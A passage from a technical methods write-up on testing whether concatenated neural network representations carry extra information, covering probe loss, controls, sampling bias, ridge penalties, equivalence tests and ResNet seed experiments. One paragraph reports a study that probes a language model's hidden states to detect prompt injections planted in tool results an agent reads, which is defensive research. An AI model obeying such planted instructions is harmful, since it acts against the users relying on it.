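On the test set, the loss on Φ2 minus the joint probe's loss estimates the gain from adding Φ1, and the loss on Φ1 minus the joint probe's loss estimates the gain from adding Φ2. The test uses loss because the definitions and theorems concern loss, and because loss can fall even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose an example has two possible labels, and the probability of the correct one rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The cross-entropy falls from 0.74 bits to 0.15, but the accuracy stays the same because the correct label was already the more probable one.

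A few confident mistakes can raise cross-entropy substantially. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, it has a loss of about 10 bits on that example, so one such mistake in a hundred examples adds about 0.1 bits to the average. If adding features improves accuracy but raises the loss, the joint probe is probably overconfident and needs a stronger regularization penalty.

Zhang and Bottou report their probing results as accuracies, as do Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. Accuracies are easier to understand. A clear rise in held-out accuracy is good evidence that the added features help, but the lack of a rise does not show that the representations are equivalent.

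With several labels, one should compute the gain for each label before averaging. *How to Embed Matters* (2026), a study of representations of satellite images, compares each concatenation with the better of its two parts on every task, and separately with the part that has the best overall score. Suppose Φ1 has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on two labels, Φ2 has 0.8 and 0.2, and the concatenation has 0.2 on both. The average loss falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the concatenation doesn't beat the better part on either label. Each representation contains information that the other lacks, but about a different label.

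### Repeat what the claim generalises over

A claim about two particular networks requires repeated probes of each, but a claim about two training methods requires several networks trained with each method. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a paper on contrastive learning, trained four encoders and fitted five probes to each, using different random seeds. It then averaged the five results for each encoder. Averaging within each encoder first is right because the twenty runs contain only four independent encoders. The paper chose the training settings by validation accuracy and reported the corresponding test accuracy.

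*Scaling of Wireless Foundation Models via Representation Diversity and Multi-Branch Architectures* (Mohamed, Aboulfotouh and Abou-Zeid, 2026) uses 20 seeds to probe networks trained on radio signals. Each seed split the labelled data afresh but kept the same networks. The spread of the results therefore includes variation from the choice of examples but not from retraining the networks.

### Controls for a positive gain

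If the probes are well trained and the held-out loss falls reliably, Φ1 contains information that Φ2 lacks. But Alain and Bengio found that even random, untrained features can help a linear probe, so a lower loss does not by itself show that the two networks learned different things. Four controls narrow down why the loss fell.

**A single network as wide as the concatenation** tests whether one larger network would have done as well. Zhang and Bottou trained versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. The widest has as many final features as four ordinary copies joined together, but about four times as many parameters as those copies combined (375 million against 94 million). Mohamed and colleagues compared three joined encoders of 256 features each with single encoders of 768. If the wide network matches the concatenation, the gain is still real, but a larger network of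 the same kind would have learned the missing information.

The control network has to use its width. Zhang and Bottou also joined four ResNet-50s at their last layers and trained them as one network from the start, with exactly the same architecture as the concatenation. A linear classifier on the features of one ResNet-50 reached 74% accuracy on the ImageNet training images, while classifiers on each of the other three stayed below 10%.

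**Fixing the total number of features** controls for size more directly. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues randomly drew 25% of one network's features and 75% of the other's, or half of each, so that the mixture had no more features than their reference network, a ResNet-50. If such a mixture reaches a lower loss than all of Φ2, then Φ1 must contain information that Φ2 lacks, because the full concatenation can do at least as well as the mixture (Proposition 1). A larger number of features cannot explain the gain. Sampling also discards useful features, so the result is inconclusive if the mixture does no better than Φ2.

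**A second seed of the same network** gives a baseline for the gain. Two networks that differ only in their random seed usually complement each other a little, so claiming that a different architecture or training method matters requires showing that its features add more to Φ2 than those of a retrained copy of the second network do. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues kept one ResNet-50 fixed and paired it in turn with another ResNet-50 and with increasingly different models.

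**Averaging two separate probes** shows whether the weights on the two representations need to be fitted jointly. The average of a probe on Φ1 and a probe on Φ2 is a linear probe on the concatenation, but its two sets of weights are fitted separately. In the earlier example with the label a + b, averaging the separate probes lowers the squared loss from 1 to 1/2, while the joint probe lowers it to 0. With the label a and the representations {b} and {a + b}, the average has a loss of 5/8, which is worse than the 1/2 of the better single probe, while the joint probe's loss is again 0.

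If averaging the separate probes' predictions achieves most of the joint probe's gain, each block already makes useful predictions, and the errors in those predictions partly cancel. If the average beats the joint probe on held-out data, the joint probe has not reached its optimum. When the probes output class scores, differences in confidence can spoil a simple average. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to calibrate each model by dividing its scores by a constant before averaging the predictions.

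### Find out where the gain comes from

With three or more blocks, leaving one out shows whether the others can replace it. Mohamed and colleagues set one encoder's features to zero and evaluated the result again. Retraining the probe on the remaining blocks is safer, because a fixed probe may depend on features that a retrained one would not need. Suppose two blocks each consist of the feature a, which is also the label, and the probe gives each copy a weight of 1/2. Setting one copy to zero leaves the prediction a/2 and a squared loss of a²/4, even though that copy added no information to the other. A retrained probe doubles the remaining weight and has no loss.

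Another diagnostic, the share of the probe's total weight that falls on each block, does not show whether the probe needs that block. In the same example, each copy has a share of 50%, although the probe needs only one of them. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, every encoder received at least 23% of the weight on every task, yet on some tasks removing one of the encoders did not hurt the results. The shares show which features a particular probe uses, and they are meaningful only if the features have the same scale.

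A more informative check splits Φ1 into two parts. For each feature in Φ1, we fit a linear regression on the training examples that predicts it from Φ2. The predictions form one part and the residuals (the prediction errors) form the other. We then add each part to Φ2 separately and train a new probe each time. In theory, the predictions cannot lower the optimal loss because they are weighted sums of features in Φ2, so the residuals must account for the whole gain.

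The check is useful because real probes can behave differently from the theory. If adding the predictable part lowers the held-out loss, the improvement comes from how the probe was penalised or trained, since that part contains nothing new. When Mohamed and colleagues split a representation this way, the predictable part added nothing beyond noise on any of six tasks. The residuals kept most of the gain in most cases, but only about half in one.

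### Read the result

The table shows what each combination of gains means. "No gain" means a gain too small to distinguish from zero, given the uncertainty of the estimates.

| Adding Φ1 to Φ2 | Adding Φ2 to Φ1 | Meaning for this label and data | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | No gain | Φ1 and Φ2 carry equivalent information | Both losses are well below the loss without features |
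| Gain | No gain | Φ1 contains all the information in Φ2, and more | Other layers of the second network do not close the gap |
| No gain | Gain | Φ2 contains all the information in Φ1, and more | Other layers of the first network do not close the gap |
| Gain | Gain | Each contains information that the other lacks | Both gains exceed the reference gain from a second seed |

The condition in the first row guards against a tie between two useless representations. *SynCo* (2026) probed for a label that depends on how a texture is paired with a colour. One block encoded the texture and the other the colour, but linear probes on each block and on both together scored 50%, which is chance. A probe on a representation that fused the two reached 78%.

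For a worked example, take the following invented losses for a task with four equally common classes.

| Input to the probe (invented results) | Held-out loss in bits |
|---|---|
| No features | 2.00 |
| Φ1 | 0.90 |
| Φ2 | 0.80 |
| Φ1 and Φ2 | 0.65 |
| Φ1 and a second seed of the first network | 0.84 |
| Φ2 and a second seed of the second network | 0.75 |
| Half of the features of each network | 0.72 |
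| One network as wide as the concatenation | 0.74 |
| Average of the separate probes on Φ1 and Φ2 | 0.69 |

Adding Φ1 to Φ2 lowers the loss by 0.15 bits, and adding Φ2 to Φ1 lowers it by 0.25. If these differences are larger than the uncertainty, the result matches the last row of the outcome table. Φ2 scores better on its own, but it still lacks something that Φ1 contains. Adding a second seed of the same network lowers the loss by only 0.05 bits for Φ2 and 0.06 for Φ1, so most of each gain comes from the difference between the two kinds of network.

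The number of features does not explain the gains either. Combining half of each network's features gives a lower loss than using all the features of either network alone, and the wide network's loss is 0.09 bits higher than the concatenation's. Averaging the separate probes accounts for 0.11 of the 0.15-bit reduction in loss on Φ2, so only a small part of the gain depends on probing the features jointly.

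With the same separate losses, a joint loss of 0.80 would put the result in the third row, because Φ1 would add nothing to Φ2. A joint loss of 0.83 would fit no row. If it were reliable, it would mean, by Proposition 1, that the joint probe had stopped too early, had a badly chosen penalty or had fitted chance patterns in its training data.

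## Errors caused by limited data and by regularisation

By Proposition 1, adding features never raises the optimal loss, but it can raise the held-out loss of a trained probe. Training estimates every weight from a limited number of examples, and errors in the weights add to the loss. The measured gain can therefore be negative when the true gain is positive. It can also be positive when the true gain is zero, if the added features happen to compensate for a badly chosen regularisation penalty.

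### Useful features can raise the measured loss

We can calculate the added loss exactly in one simple case. Suppose the label is a weighted sum of d features plus independent noise of variance σ², and the features follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. We fit the weights by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error on n training examples without a penalty. The expected squared error on new examples is then σ² from the noise plus σ²d/(n − d − 1) from the errors in the weights, provided that n is greater than d + 1.

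*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that the excess loss is σ²d/(n − d − 1) for Gaussian features. Let X be the n × d matrix of training features, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features. The errors in the fitted weights have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the excess loss is the average of σ² tr(Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For Gaussian features, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). Multiplying this by Σ gives the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1, which has trace d/(n − d − 1).

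With n = 5,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.69σ² for the d = 2,048 features of one ResNet-50 and 4.5σ² for the d = 4,096 features of two. The excess grows more than sixfold because doubling d also cuts n − d − 1 from 2,951 to 903.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives the exact expected loss of least squares on any subset of Gaussian features, treating whatever the subset cannot predict as noise. A probe trained on n examples of Φ2, which has d₂ features, therefore has an expected held-out loss of C*(Φ2)(n − 1)/(n − d₂ − 1), where C*(Φ2) is the lowest loss a linear probe on Φ2 can achieve. Adding d₁ features lowers the expected held-out loss only if they remove more than a fraction d₁/(n − d₂ − 1) of C*(Φ2). For two blocks of 2,048 features, that fraction is 69% with 5,000 examples, 10% with about 22,500 and 1% with about 207,000.

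The next table applies the formula to two blocks of 2,048 features, where C*(Φ2) is 1 and adding Φ1 lowers the optimal loss to 0.8. (In the last column, each input receives the Φ1 features of some other input, a control explained below.)

| Training examples | Φ2 | Φ1 and Φ2 | Φ2 and shuffled Φ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.69 | 4.43 | 5.54 |
| 20,000 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| 100,000 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
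| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With 5,000 examples, a researcher would see the loss more than double and might conclude that Φ1 adds nothing.

Real features are not Gaussian, but this is no reason to expect a smaller error. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) assumed that the label is linear in the features, with noise of constant variance σ². He proved that the excess loss of least squares is then at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for any distribution in which no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For 4,096 features and 5,000 examples, this bound is only about 0.2% below the Gaussian value. A penalty on the weights can give a smaller error than plain least squares, but it introduces the problems described below.

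Hewitt and colleagues treat probe training as an approximation to the lowest loss in the probe family, so they set aside the question of how many examples a probe needs. This is reasonable when examples far outnumber features, but not when the representations are the last layers of two large networks and there are only a few thousand labelled inputs.

Joining features slightly lowered probe performance in a recent experiment on a language model. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect whether a tool result that an AI agent had just read contained planted instructions. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one. In Qwen3-8B, linear probes on single layers had a mean AUROC of 0.964 over four layers,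 compared with 0.956 when each probe used three adjacent layers joined together.

The training settings alone could explain the drop. The joined probes had three times as many weights as the single-layer probes but used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, and changing the learning rate and batch size moved the mean for single-layer probes between 0.919 and 0.970. The test data could also have contributed, because it came from tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from the training set, and Proposition 1 does not cover a probe trained on one distribution and tested on another. The best joined probe reached 0.971, against 0.972 for the best single layer, so the drop is poor evidence that the neighbouring layers lack useful information.

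### Gains from features that contain nothing

Adding columns of random numbers to a probe's inputs can improve the probe. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, explain this with a theorem by Kobak and colleagues about ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared error. Suppose we add q such columns, each with variance λ/q, and fit least squares without a penalty, choosing the smallest weights if several solutions fit equally well. As q grows, the predictions converge to those of ridge regression with penalty λ.

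This is because the noise values added to each example form a vector of squared length close to λ, and the vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The noise columns therefore let the probe fit part of each training label separately, without changing the weights on the real features. They contribute almost nothing to the prediction for a new example. In a simulation with 100 examples and 75 features, of which only five were useful, Mentch and Zhou found that the test error fell as they added more noise columns.

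Tuning the ridge penalty well removes most of the benefit of adding noise features. According to *Regularization Trade-offs with Fake Features* (2022), noise features make up for a penalty that is too small, but may raise the error when the penalty is already large enough. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) found that with many noise features of well-chosen variance, performance approaches that of optimally tuned ridge regression on the useful features alone.

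The false gain can be large when an unpenalised probe has almost as many features as examples. Suppose that Φ2 has 4,096 features that together explain a variance of 1 in the label, and that the label noise has a variance of 0.04. With 4,300 training examples, the formula of Belkin and colleagues gives an expected held-out loss of 0.85. Adding 4,096 columns of pure noise, with the same variance as the real features, lowers it to 0.56, although the optimal loss is 0.04 with or without the added columns. The problem is easy to miss because both losses are well below 1.04, the loss of a probe without features.

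Adding an exact copy of Φ2 to the probe's input can also lower the held-out loss if the regularisation penalty was too strong. The probe can make the same predictions by giving each copy half the original weight, which halves the sum of squared weights. With λ unchanged, this halves the penalty on those predictions.

An experimenter can expose such gains by replacing Φ1 with a block that cannot contain anything useful and repeating the whole procedure, including the tuning. The replacement can be a block of random numbers of the same size, or Φ1 with its rows shuffled so that each input receives the features of another input. Shuffling whole rows preserves the number of features, their scales and the correlations among them, but breaks their connection with the label. The rows should be shuffled separately within the training, validation and test sets. The features of an untrained network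 are unsuitable as a replacement because even they can help a linear probe.

The probe has to be retrained on the shuffled block. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that shuffling a feature freely causes extrapolation errors, because an already trained model must then predict for combinations of features unlike any in its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) notes that, with retraining, the advantage of shuffling a feature over dropping it is that the fitting procedure keeps the same complexity.

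The same control helps with the opposite error. In the table above, the real and the shuffled joint probes have the same number of features, so limited data multiplies both losses by the same factor. Their ratio is 0.8 in every row, which is the true ratio of C*(Φ1 ∪ Φ2) to C*(Φ2). Even with 5,000 examples, the comparison with shuffled features would show that Φ1 is useful. The ratio is exact only for Gaussian features and plain least squares, but comparing probes of equal size is sensible in general.

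Shuffling Φ1 also destroys its correlation with Φ2, which is usually strong when both networks process the same inputs. A shuffled block therefore cannot reveal a gain that arises because Φ1 partly duplicates Φ2 and so weakens the penalty. For linear probes, we can keep the correlation by splitting Φ1 into the part predictable from Φ2 and the residuals, as in the earlier diagnostic, then shuffling only the residuals and adding them back. The new block has nearly the same correlations with Φ2 as the real one, but cannot lower the optimal loss.

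### One penalty for two blocks

When all features share the same penalty, a probe can underuse a block of small-scale features. For example, let a and b again be independent with variance 1, let the label be a + b, and let Φ2 be {a} and Φ1 be {b/10}. We minimise the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, with λ = 0.1. When features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the ideal contribution of a feature with variance v by v/(v + λ). The probe therefore keeps 91% of the contribution of a but only 9% of that of b/10, whose variance is 0.01. The joint probe has a loss of 0.83 and the probe on Φ2 a loss of 1.01. The measured gain is 0.17, although the true gain is 1.

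Standardising the features solves the problem in this example, but the blocks may still need different penalties, as separate probes do. If Φ2 has a few hundred reliable features and Φ1 has ten thousand that are mostly useless, a penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting to Φ1 will also suppress useful features in Φ2.

Neuroscientists meet this problem when they predict brain activity from several descriptions of a film or a story at once. Their solution is banded ridge regression, which gives each block its own penalty. For two blocks X₁ and X₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, it minimises

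‖X₁w₁ + X₂w₂ − y‖² + λ₁‖w₁‖² + λ₂‖w₂‖²

and chooses λ₁ and λ₂ by validation. As Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, show, this is the same as dividing each block by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression. A very large λ₁ effectively removes the first block. In their simulations with useless blocks, ordinary ridge regression overfitted those blocks, while banded ridge regression ignored them and predicted best.

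For the concatenation test, using a separate penalty for each representation restores something like Proposition 1. If the search includes the best penalty for Φ2 alone, combined with a λ₁ large enough to make Φ1's weights effectively zero, the chosen joint probe cannot do noticeably worse than the Φ2 probe on the validation data. It can still do worse on the test data, because trying more combinations gives more chances to fit the validation data by luck. The shuffled block should therefore go through the same search.

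A grid search is practical with two blocks. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* tried 20 regularisation strengths, logarithmically spaced from 1 to 1,000, and a full 20-by-20 grid would require 400 fits. The number of fits grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues used random search to fit 22 blocks to recordings from a person watching short films.

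Like the shares of weight discussed earlier, the penalties are weak evidence of which block contains the information. If two blocks are identical, banded ridge regression may use either or both, depending on small chance differences in the search.

### Why the usual interval fails at zero

Experimenters usually judge a gain by subtracting the joint probe's loss from the Φ2 probe's loss on each test example, averaging the differences, and reporting the average plus or minus about two standard errors. This works when the true gain is clearly positive and the probes are close to their optimum, but it fails when the gain is zero.

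*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines the importance of a group of features as the predictive performance that the best possible predictor loses when it can't use that group. If the group is Φ1 and the predictors are linear, this is the concatenation gain, apart from the choice of scale. By Proposition 1 the gain can't be negative, so zero is its lowest possible value.

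At that edge, the best probe on Φ2 alone and the best probe on both blocks make identical predictions. With more training data, the difference in loss between the fitted probes therefore shrinks towards zero on every test example, so the average difference and its standard error shrink together. The remaining difference comes from errors in the fitted weights, and the ratio of the average to its standard error need not follow the normal distribution that the interval assumes.

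A rough calculation for least squares shows how far the interval can be from the true gain. Suppose Φ1 adds d₁ useless features, training examples far outnumber features, and the test set is as large as the training set. The measured gain is about −σ²d₁/n and its standard error is about 2σ²√d₁/n, so the estimate lies about √d₁/2 standard errors below zero, or 23 standard errors for 2,048 added features. The interval is correct for the two trained probes, since the larger one really is worse, but it excludes the true gain of zero.

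Williamson and colleagues address this problem by measuring the two losses on different examples. They divide the data into six parts and, for each part, train probes on the other five. They record the joint probe's loss on three of the parts and the Φ2 probe's loss on the other three. The difference between the two averages estimates the gain. Because the averages come from different examples, the standard error of this difference doesn't vanish when the probes agree. It is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two probes' losses and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples.

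Comparing the probes on separate halves of the data is less precise than comparing them on the same examples. Suppose that each probe's loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit across examples and that the two losses have a correlation of 0.95. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.003 bits when both probes are tested on the same examples and 0.02 bits when each is tested on a separate half. Using separate halves would require 40 times as many examples to match the smaller error.

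Using separate examples corrects the standard error but does not remove the errors in the weights. The theory holds only if the excess loss shrinks faster than 1/√n. For a linear probe on d features, the excess loss is roughly proportional to d/n, so n must be much larger than d², which is about 17 million for 4,096 features. With less data, useless features tend to produce a negative gain if the probe is trained without a penalty.

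Other learners can produce the opposite bias. Mentch and Zhou applied the test to ensembles of decision trees trained on 500 examples, with separate test sets for the two ensembles. The added features were pure noise, so a test at the 5% level should have found a gain about 5% of the time. With many noise features and a weak signal, it found one almost 30% of the time, because the noise actually improved the ensembles' predictions.

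Replacing the added features with fresh noise from the same distribution, instead of dropping them, returned the rate of false gains to about 5%. But when the tested noise correlated with a useful feature and the replacement did not, the test produced false gains very often, except when the signal was weakest. In a concatenation test, Φ1 usually correlates with Φ2, which is a strong reason to shuffle only the residuals.

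### Showing that a gain is negligible

A gain that does not differ significantly from zero does not establish equivalence. If the estimated gain is 0.01 bits with a standard error of 0.02, the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.05, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain of 0.05 bits. A smaller test set would widen the interval and make a significant result even less likely, so treating non-significance as equivalence would make it easier to conclude equivalence from less data.

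A finite experiment can show that a gain is below a margin β, the largest gain that the researcher is willing to ignore, but not that it is exactly zero. Williamson and colleagues use such a margin to test whether a gain is large enough to matter. They start from the hypothesis that the gain lies between 0 and β, and reject it if the estimate exceeds β by more than 1.64 standard errors, for a 5% error rate. To support equivalence, we instead start from the hypothesis that the gain is at least β, and reject it only if the estimate plus 1.64 standard errors is below β. Definition 3 requires both gains to pass this test. If each passes at the 5% level, the joint claim needs no further correction.

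The reversed test needs fewer test examples because it can compare both probes on the same ones. The earlier test needed separate examples for the two losses because its hypothesis included a gain of zero. The reversed test's hypothesis, that the gain is at least β, excludes zero. With the standard deviations assumed above and a margin of 0.01 bits, an 80% chance of rejecting this hypothesis when the true gain is zero requires about 6,200 test examples, compared with about 247,000 if the losses are measured on separate examples. These counts assume independent examples. If many words come from the same documents, the standard error should be calculated from document averages.

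Limited training data are a more serious problem in a test of equivalence than in a search for gains, because they can hide a real gain. In the first row of the table, Φ1 removes a fifth of the optimal loss, but the measured gain is −2.7, so any test of equivalence would pass. The experimenter should therefore compare the real block with a shuffled one of the same size, and check that the measured gain has stopped growing as the training set grows. The experimenter can also add an artificial feature to the shuffled block, made from the label plus noise, with the noise level set so that the feature lowers the optimal loss by about β. If the procedure misses this gain, its failure to find one in the real Φ1 is only weak evidence of equivalence.

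The margin must depend on the purpose of the comparison. To test whether two training methods produce different information, a natural margin is the gain from adding a second seed of the same network, measured on separate data. In the previous section's invented example, that would be 0.05 bits for additions to Φ2 and 0.06 bits for additions to Φ1. To decide whether one network can replace two in a product, the margin could be the smallest improvement that would justify running both. A third option is a fixed share of the reduction in loss that Φ2 already achieves. In the example, Φ2 lowered the loss from 2.00 to 0.80 bits, so a margin of 2% of that reduction would be 0.024 bits.

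Researchers should fix the margin, like the label, before they see the test losses, whichever rule they use. Almost any interval will support equivalence if they can widen the margin afterwards. Reporting the interval lets readers apply a stricter margin if they prefer one.

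## Results for networks that differ only in their random seed

The random seed of a training run sets the network's starting weights, the order of its training examples and any random changes to those examples, such as cropping. Networks that differ only in their seed share a design, a data set and an objective, so any difference in the information they carry must come from these random choices. They usually end up about equally accurate.

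Zhang and Bottou looked for such differences by training ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. They froze the copies, joined the features from the last internal layer of each, and trained a linear classifier on the result. They call the joined representation of n separately trained networks CATn, so CAT10 has 20,480 features.

### Gains on ImageNet and on other tasks

The joined features were tested on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist 2018, which contains photographs of thousands of species. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

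| Representation | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 73.23 | 90.57 |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 72.65 | 90.86 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 74.81 | 92.13 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained jointly | 94 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 74.06 | 90.61 |
| CAT2 | 47 | 77.57 | 43.26 | 76.10 | 91.86 |
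| CAT4 | 94 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 78.19 | 93.09 |
| CAT10 | 235 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 79.61 | 93.75 |

Joining ten networks raises accuracy by 2.8 points on ImageNet, 11.7 on iNaturalist, 6.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. Making a single network four times as wide raises it by about the same amount on ImageNet, 2.9 points, but by at most 1.6 points on the other tasks. CAT4 has as many final features as that wide network and a quarter of the parameters, yet beats it by 7.8 points on iNaturalist, so neither feature count nor parameter count explains the gain.

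The gain also levels off sooner on ImageNet than on iNaturalist. Adding a second network gives 72% of CAT10's gain on ImageNet but only 46% on iNaturalist. Going from four networks to ten adds 0.2 points on ImageNet and 3.1 on iNaturalist. The pattern is the same for ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Its ImageNet accuracy rises from 77.89% with one copy to 80.14% with five and 80.18% with ten. On iNaturalist, the corresponding figures are 39.70%, 50.32% and 52.73%.

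Zhang and Bottou conclude that the joined features carry "little additional information" about the training task and much more about other tasks. Given Theorem 3, we would expect this of networks trained almost ideally, because the theorem guarantees equivalence only for the training task and data.

CAT10 improves more on the other tasks than on ImageNet, but raw percentages exaggerate the difference. It removes 11% of a single network's errors on ImageNet, 19% on iNaturalist, 24% on CIFAR-100 and 34% on CIFAR-10, so the relative improvement is about two to three times as large on the other tasks. The ImageNet gain is far too large to be due to chance, because with 50,000 validation images each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. By Definition 3, these networks do not carry equivalent information even about the labels they were trained on, unless the probes on the single networks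 were well short of their optimum.

### Training without labels

In self-supervised training, a network learns from unlabeled images. The methods here train it to represent two altered versions of an image similarly, with a safeguard against giving every image the same representation. Zhang and Bottou joined five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with one such method, SWAV, which raised accuracy from 42.35% to 49.12% on iNaturalist and from 76.85% to 81.11% on CIFAR-100.

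A single SWAV network of double width, however, does nearly as well as the five joined networks. It has 94 million parameters against their 118 million, and it reached 47.55% and 79.49%, about 1.6 points below them on each task. In the supervised experiment, by contrast, CAT4 leads the double-width network by 9.2 points on iNaturalist and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, with equal numbers of parameters. A single larger network with a different objective can apparently learn much of what a supervised network misses.

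The largest experiment used SEER networks, which Goyal and colleagues had trained on a billion Instagram images. Joining four of them gave 48.68% on iNaturalist and 78.80% on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.91% and 74.93% for the largest of the four alone. But the networks differ in size as well as seed, ranging from 141 million to 1.27 billion parameters, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of seed alone.

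### How training could lose features

Zhang and Bottou attribute the gains to training's tendency to discard features that add nothing to the others on the training task. Such a feature may still be useful on another task, where the others can't substitute for it.

A toy network shows how this can happen. In the photographs described earlier, an animal's shape a and its background d always match during training, and here the label is a. The network's two features are pa and qd, and its output layer multiplies them by p and q again, so it predicts p²a + q²d. Under squared loss, gradient descent with small steps makes p and q grow at rates proportional to their own sizes and to the same remaining error, so their ratio never changes. If p starts at 0.1 and q at 0.03, training ends with p² = 0.92 and q² = 0.08. A seed that swaps the starting values ends with p² = 0.08 and q² = 0.92, and both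 networks predict the training label perfectly.

Neither network has lost a feature so far, because a linear probe can give a small feature a large weight, but weight decay can remove a feature entirely. Suppose the background is slightly fainter than the shape, so that the network receives td instead of d, with t slightly below 1. The weight p stops growing when the pull of the remaining error balances the decay. The pull on q is then weaker by the factor t, which is too weak to offset the decay, so q shrinks to zero. A linear probe can then no longer recover the background from the network.

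This matches the earlier experiment in which weight decay improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but cut transfer to CIFAR-100 by about 20 points. In the opposite direction, weight decay improved a CIFAR-100 network from 70.4% to 76.8% on its own task and lowered its transfer to CIFAR-10 only from 78.9% to 75.9%. A task with a hundred categories presumably makes fewer features redundant than a task with ten. Some of the 20-point drop may come from the probes, though. Zhang and Bottou trained them all with the same learning rate and mention no normalisation for this experiment, so smaller features could have slowed a probe's training.

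In the toy network with weight decay, every seed drops the fainter feature, so concatenating representations from different seeds would recover nothing. Concatenation can help only if the random seed affects which features survive, and the weight-decay experiment provides no evidence that it does.

When one feature is much easier to learn than another, the random seed may have almost no effect on which one a network uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) uses a data set by Shah and colleagues in which each input combines a handwritten digit with a small picture. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the label. Shah and colleagues had found that networks used only the digit, even when they were larger, regularised or combined in ensembles.

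Yunis got networks to use the picture by training them in rounds. After each round, Yunis identified the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and prevented the next network from using them. Swapping cars and trucks while keeping the digits made late-round networks wrong more than 60% of the time, but made no difference in early rounds. A linear probe on the middle layers of five early networks could tell cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, so those layers contained some information about the picture even though the networks' predictions ignored it. Accuracy was 69.3% for five late networks, but the spread of 3.9 points makes the improvement uncertain.

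### Joint training and snapshots of one run

The jointly trained networks in the table are more direct evidence that a single run misses features. One of the four was responsible for nearly all of the joint model's performance, as described earlier, and the same happened when Zhang and Bottou trained only two ResNet-50s as one model. A linear classifier on one network reached 73.94% accuracy on the training images, compared with 18.05% for the other. Once one network predicts most labels correctly, little error remains to train the other.

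But some of the discarded features were not redundant. The four jointly trained networks score 2.5 points below CAT4 on ImageNet, so joint training missed features that would have helped on the training task itself. Under the mechanism, the optimiser finds the best solution and removes the features that solution doesn't need. Here the optimiser also ended up with a worse solution, which Zhang and Bottou attribute to the dynamics of optimisation.

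Zhang and Bottou also looked for features that a network learns and later loses. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on photographs of 100 bird species for 1,000 passes through the data, with a high learning rate, and saved a snapshot every 200 passes. They then tested the snapshots on small tasks, each with five new species and one labelled photograph per species. The best single snapshot averaged 59.7% accuracy, and the five snapshots together averaged 72.6%. They infer from this that features are "discovered and then abandoned but not accumulated". Five separately trained networks reached 67.0% when joined, compared with 63.4% for one of them.

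The inference is plausible, but a probe trained on one photograph per species is very far from its lowest expected loss. If the five snapshots respond to the same properties of a bird but with different random errors, joining them reduces the noise when photographs are compared, and accuracy rises even if the network has abandoned no features. With five photographs per species, the gain is smaller, at about 5 points (from 81.4% to 86.6%). The comparison with separate seeds is also inexact, because those networks used a different optimiser and trained for only 200 passes. A probe trained on thousands of labelled examples would show more clearly whether the earlier snapshots contain something the last one lacks.

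*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes a useful control for such an experiment. It joins copies of one network saved after successive phases of training, then uses principal component analysis to reduce the joined features to the original number, keeping the directions of largest variance. A gain that remains cannot come from having a larger probe. (The reduction can also discard a useful feature of small variance, so the absence of a gain would mean less.)

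Limited capacity probably does not explain what single networks miss in these bird tasks. Zhang and Bottou trained a single ResNet-18 to imitate five networks, and it reached 71.0% with one photograph per species, more than the five networks joined together. In the ImageNet experiments, however, a ResNet-50 trained to imitate five others did no better than an ordinary one after fine-tuning, with 64.17% against 64.19% on iNaturalist.

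### Other explanations of the gains

The same paper has the strongest counterexample to the claim that one run cannot build a rich representation. Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, another self-supervised method, and probed them for the CIFAR-100 categories.

| Representation trained with SimSiam | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 91.88 | 55.29 |
| One ResNet-18, four times as wide | 93.50 | 59.28 |
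| Two trained jointly | 91.62 | 55.67 |
| CAT2 | 92.94 | 59.40 |
| Four trained jointly | 92.54 | 64.42 |
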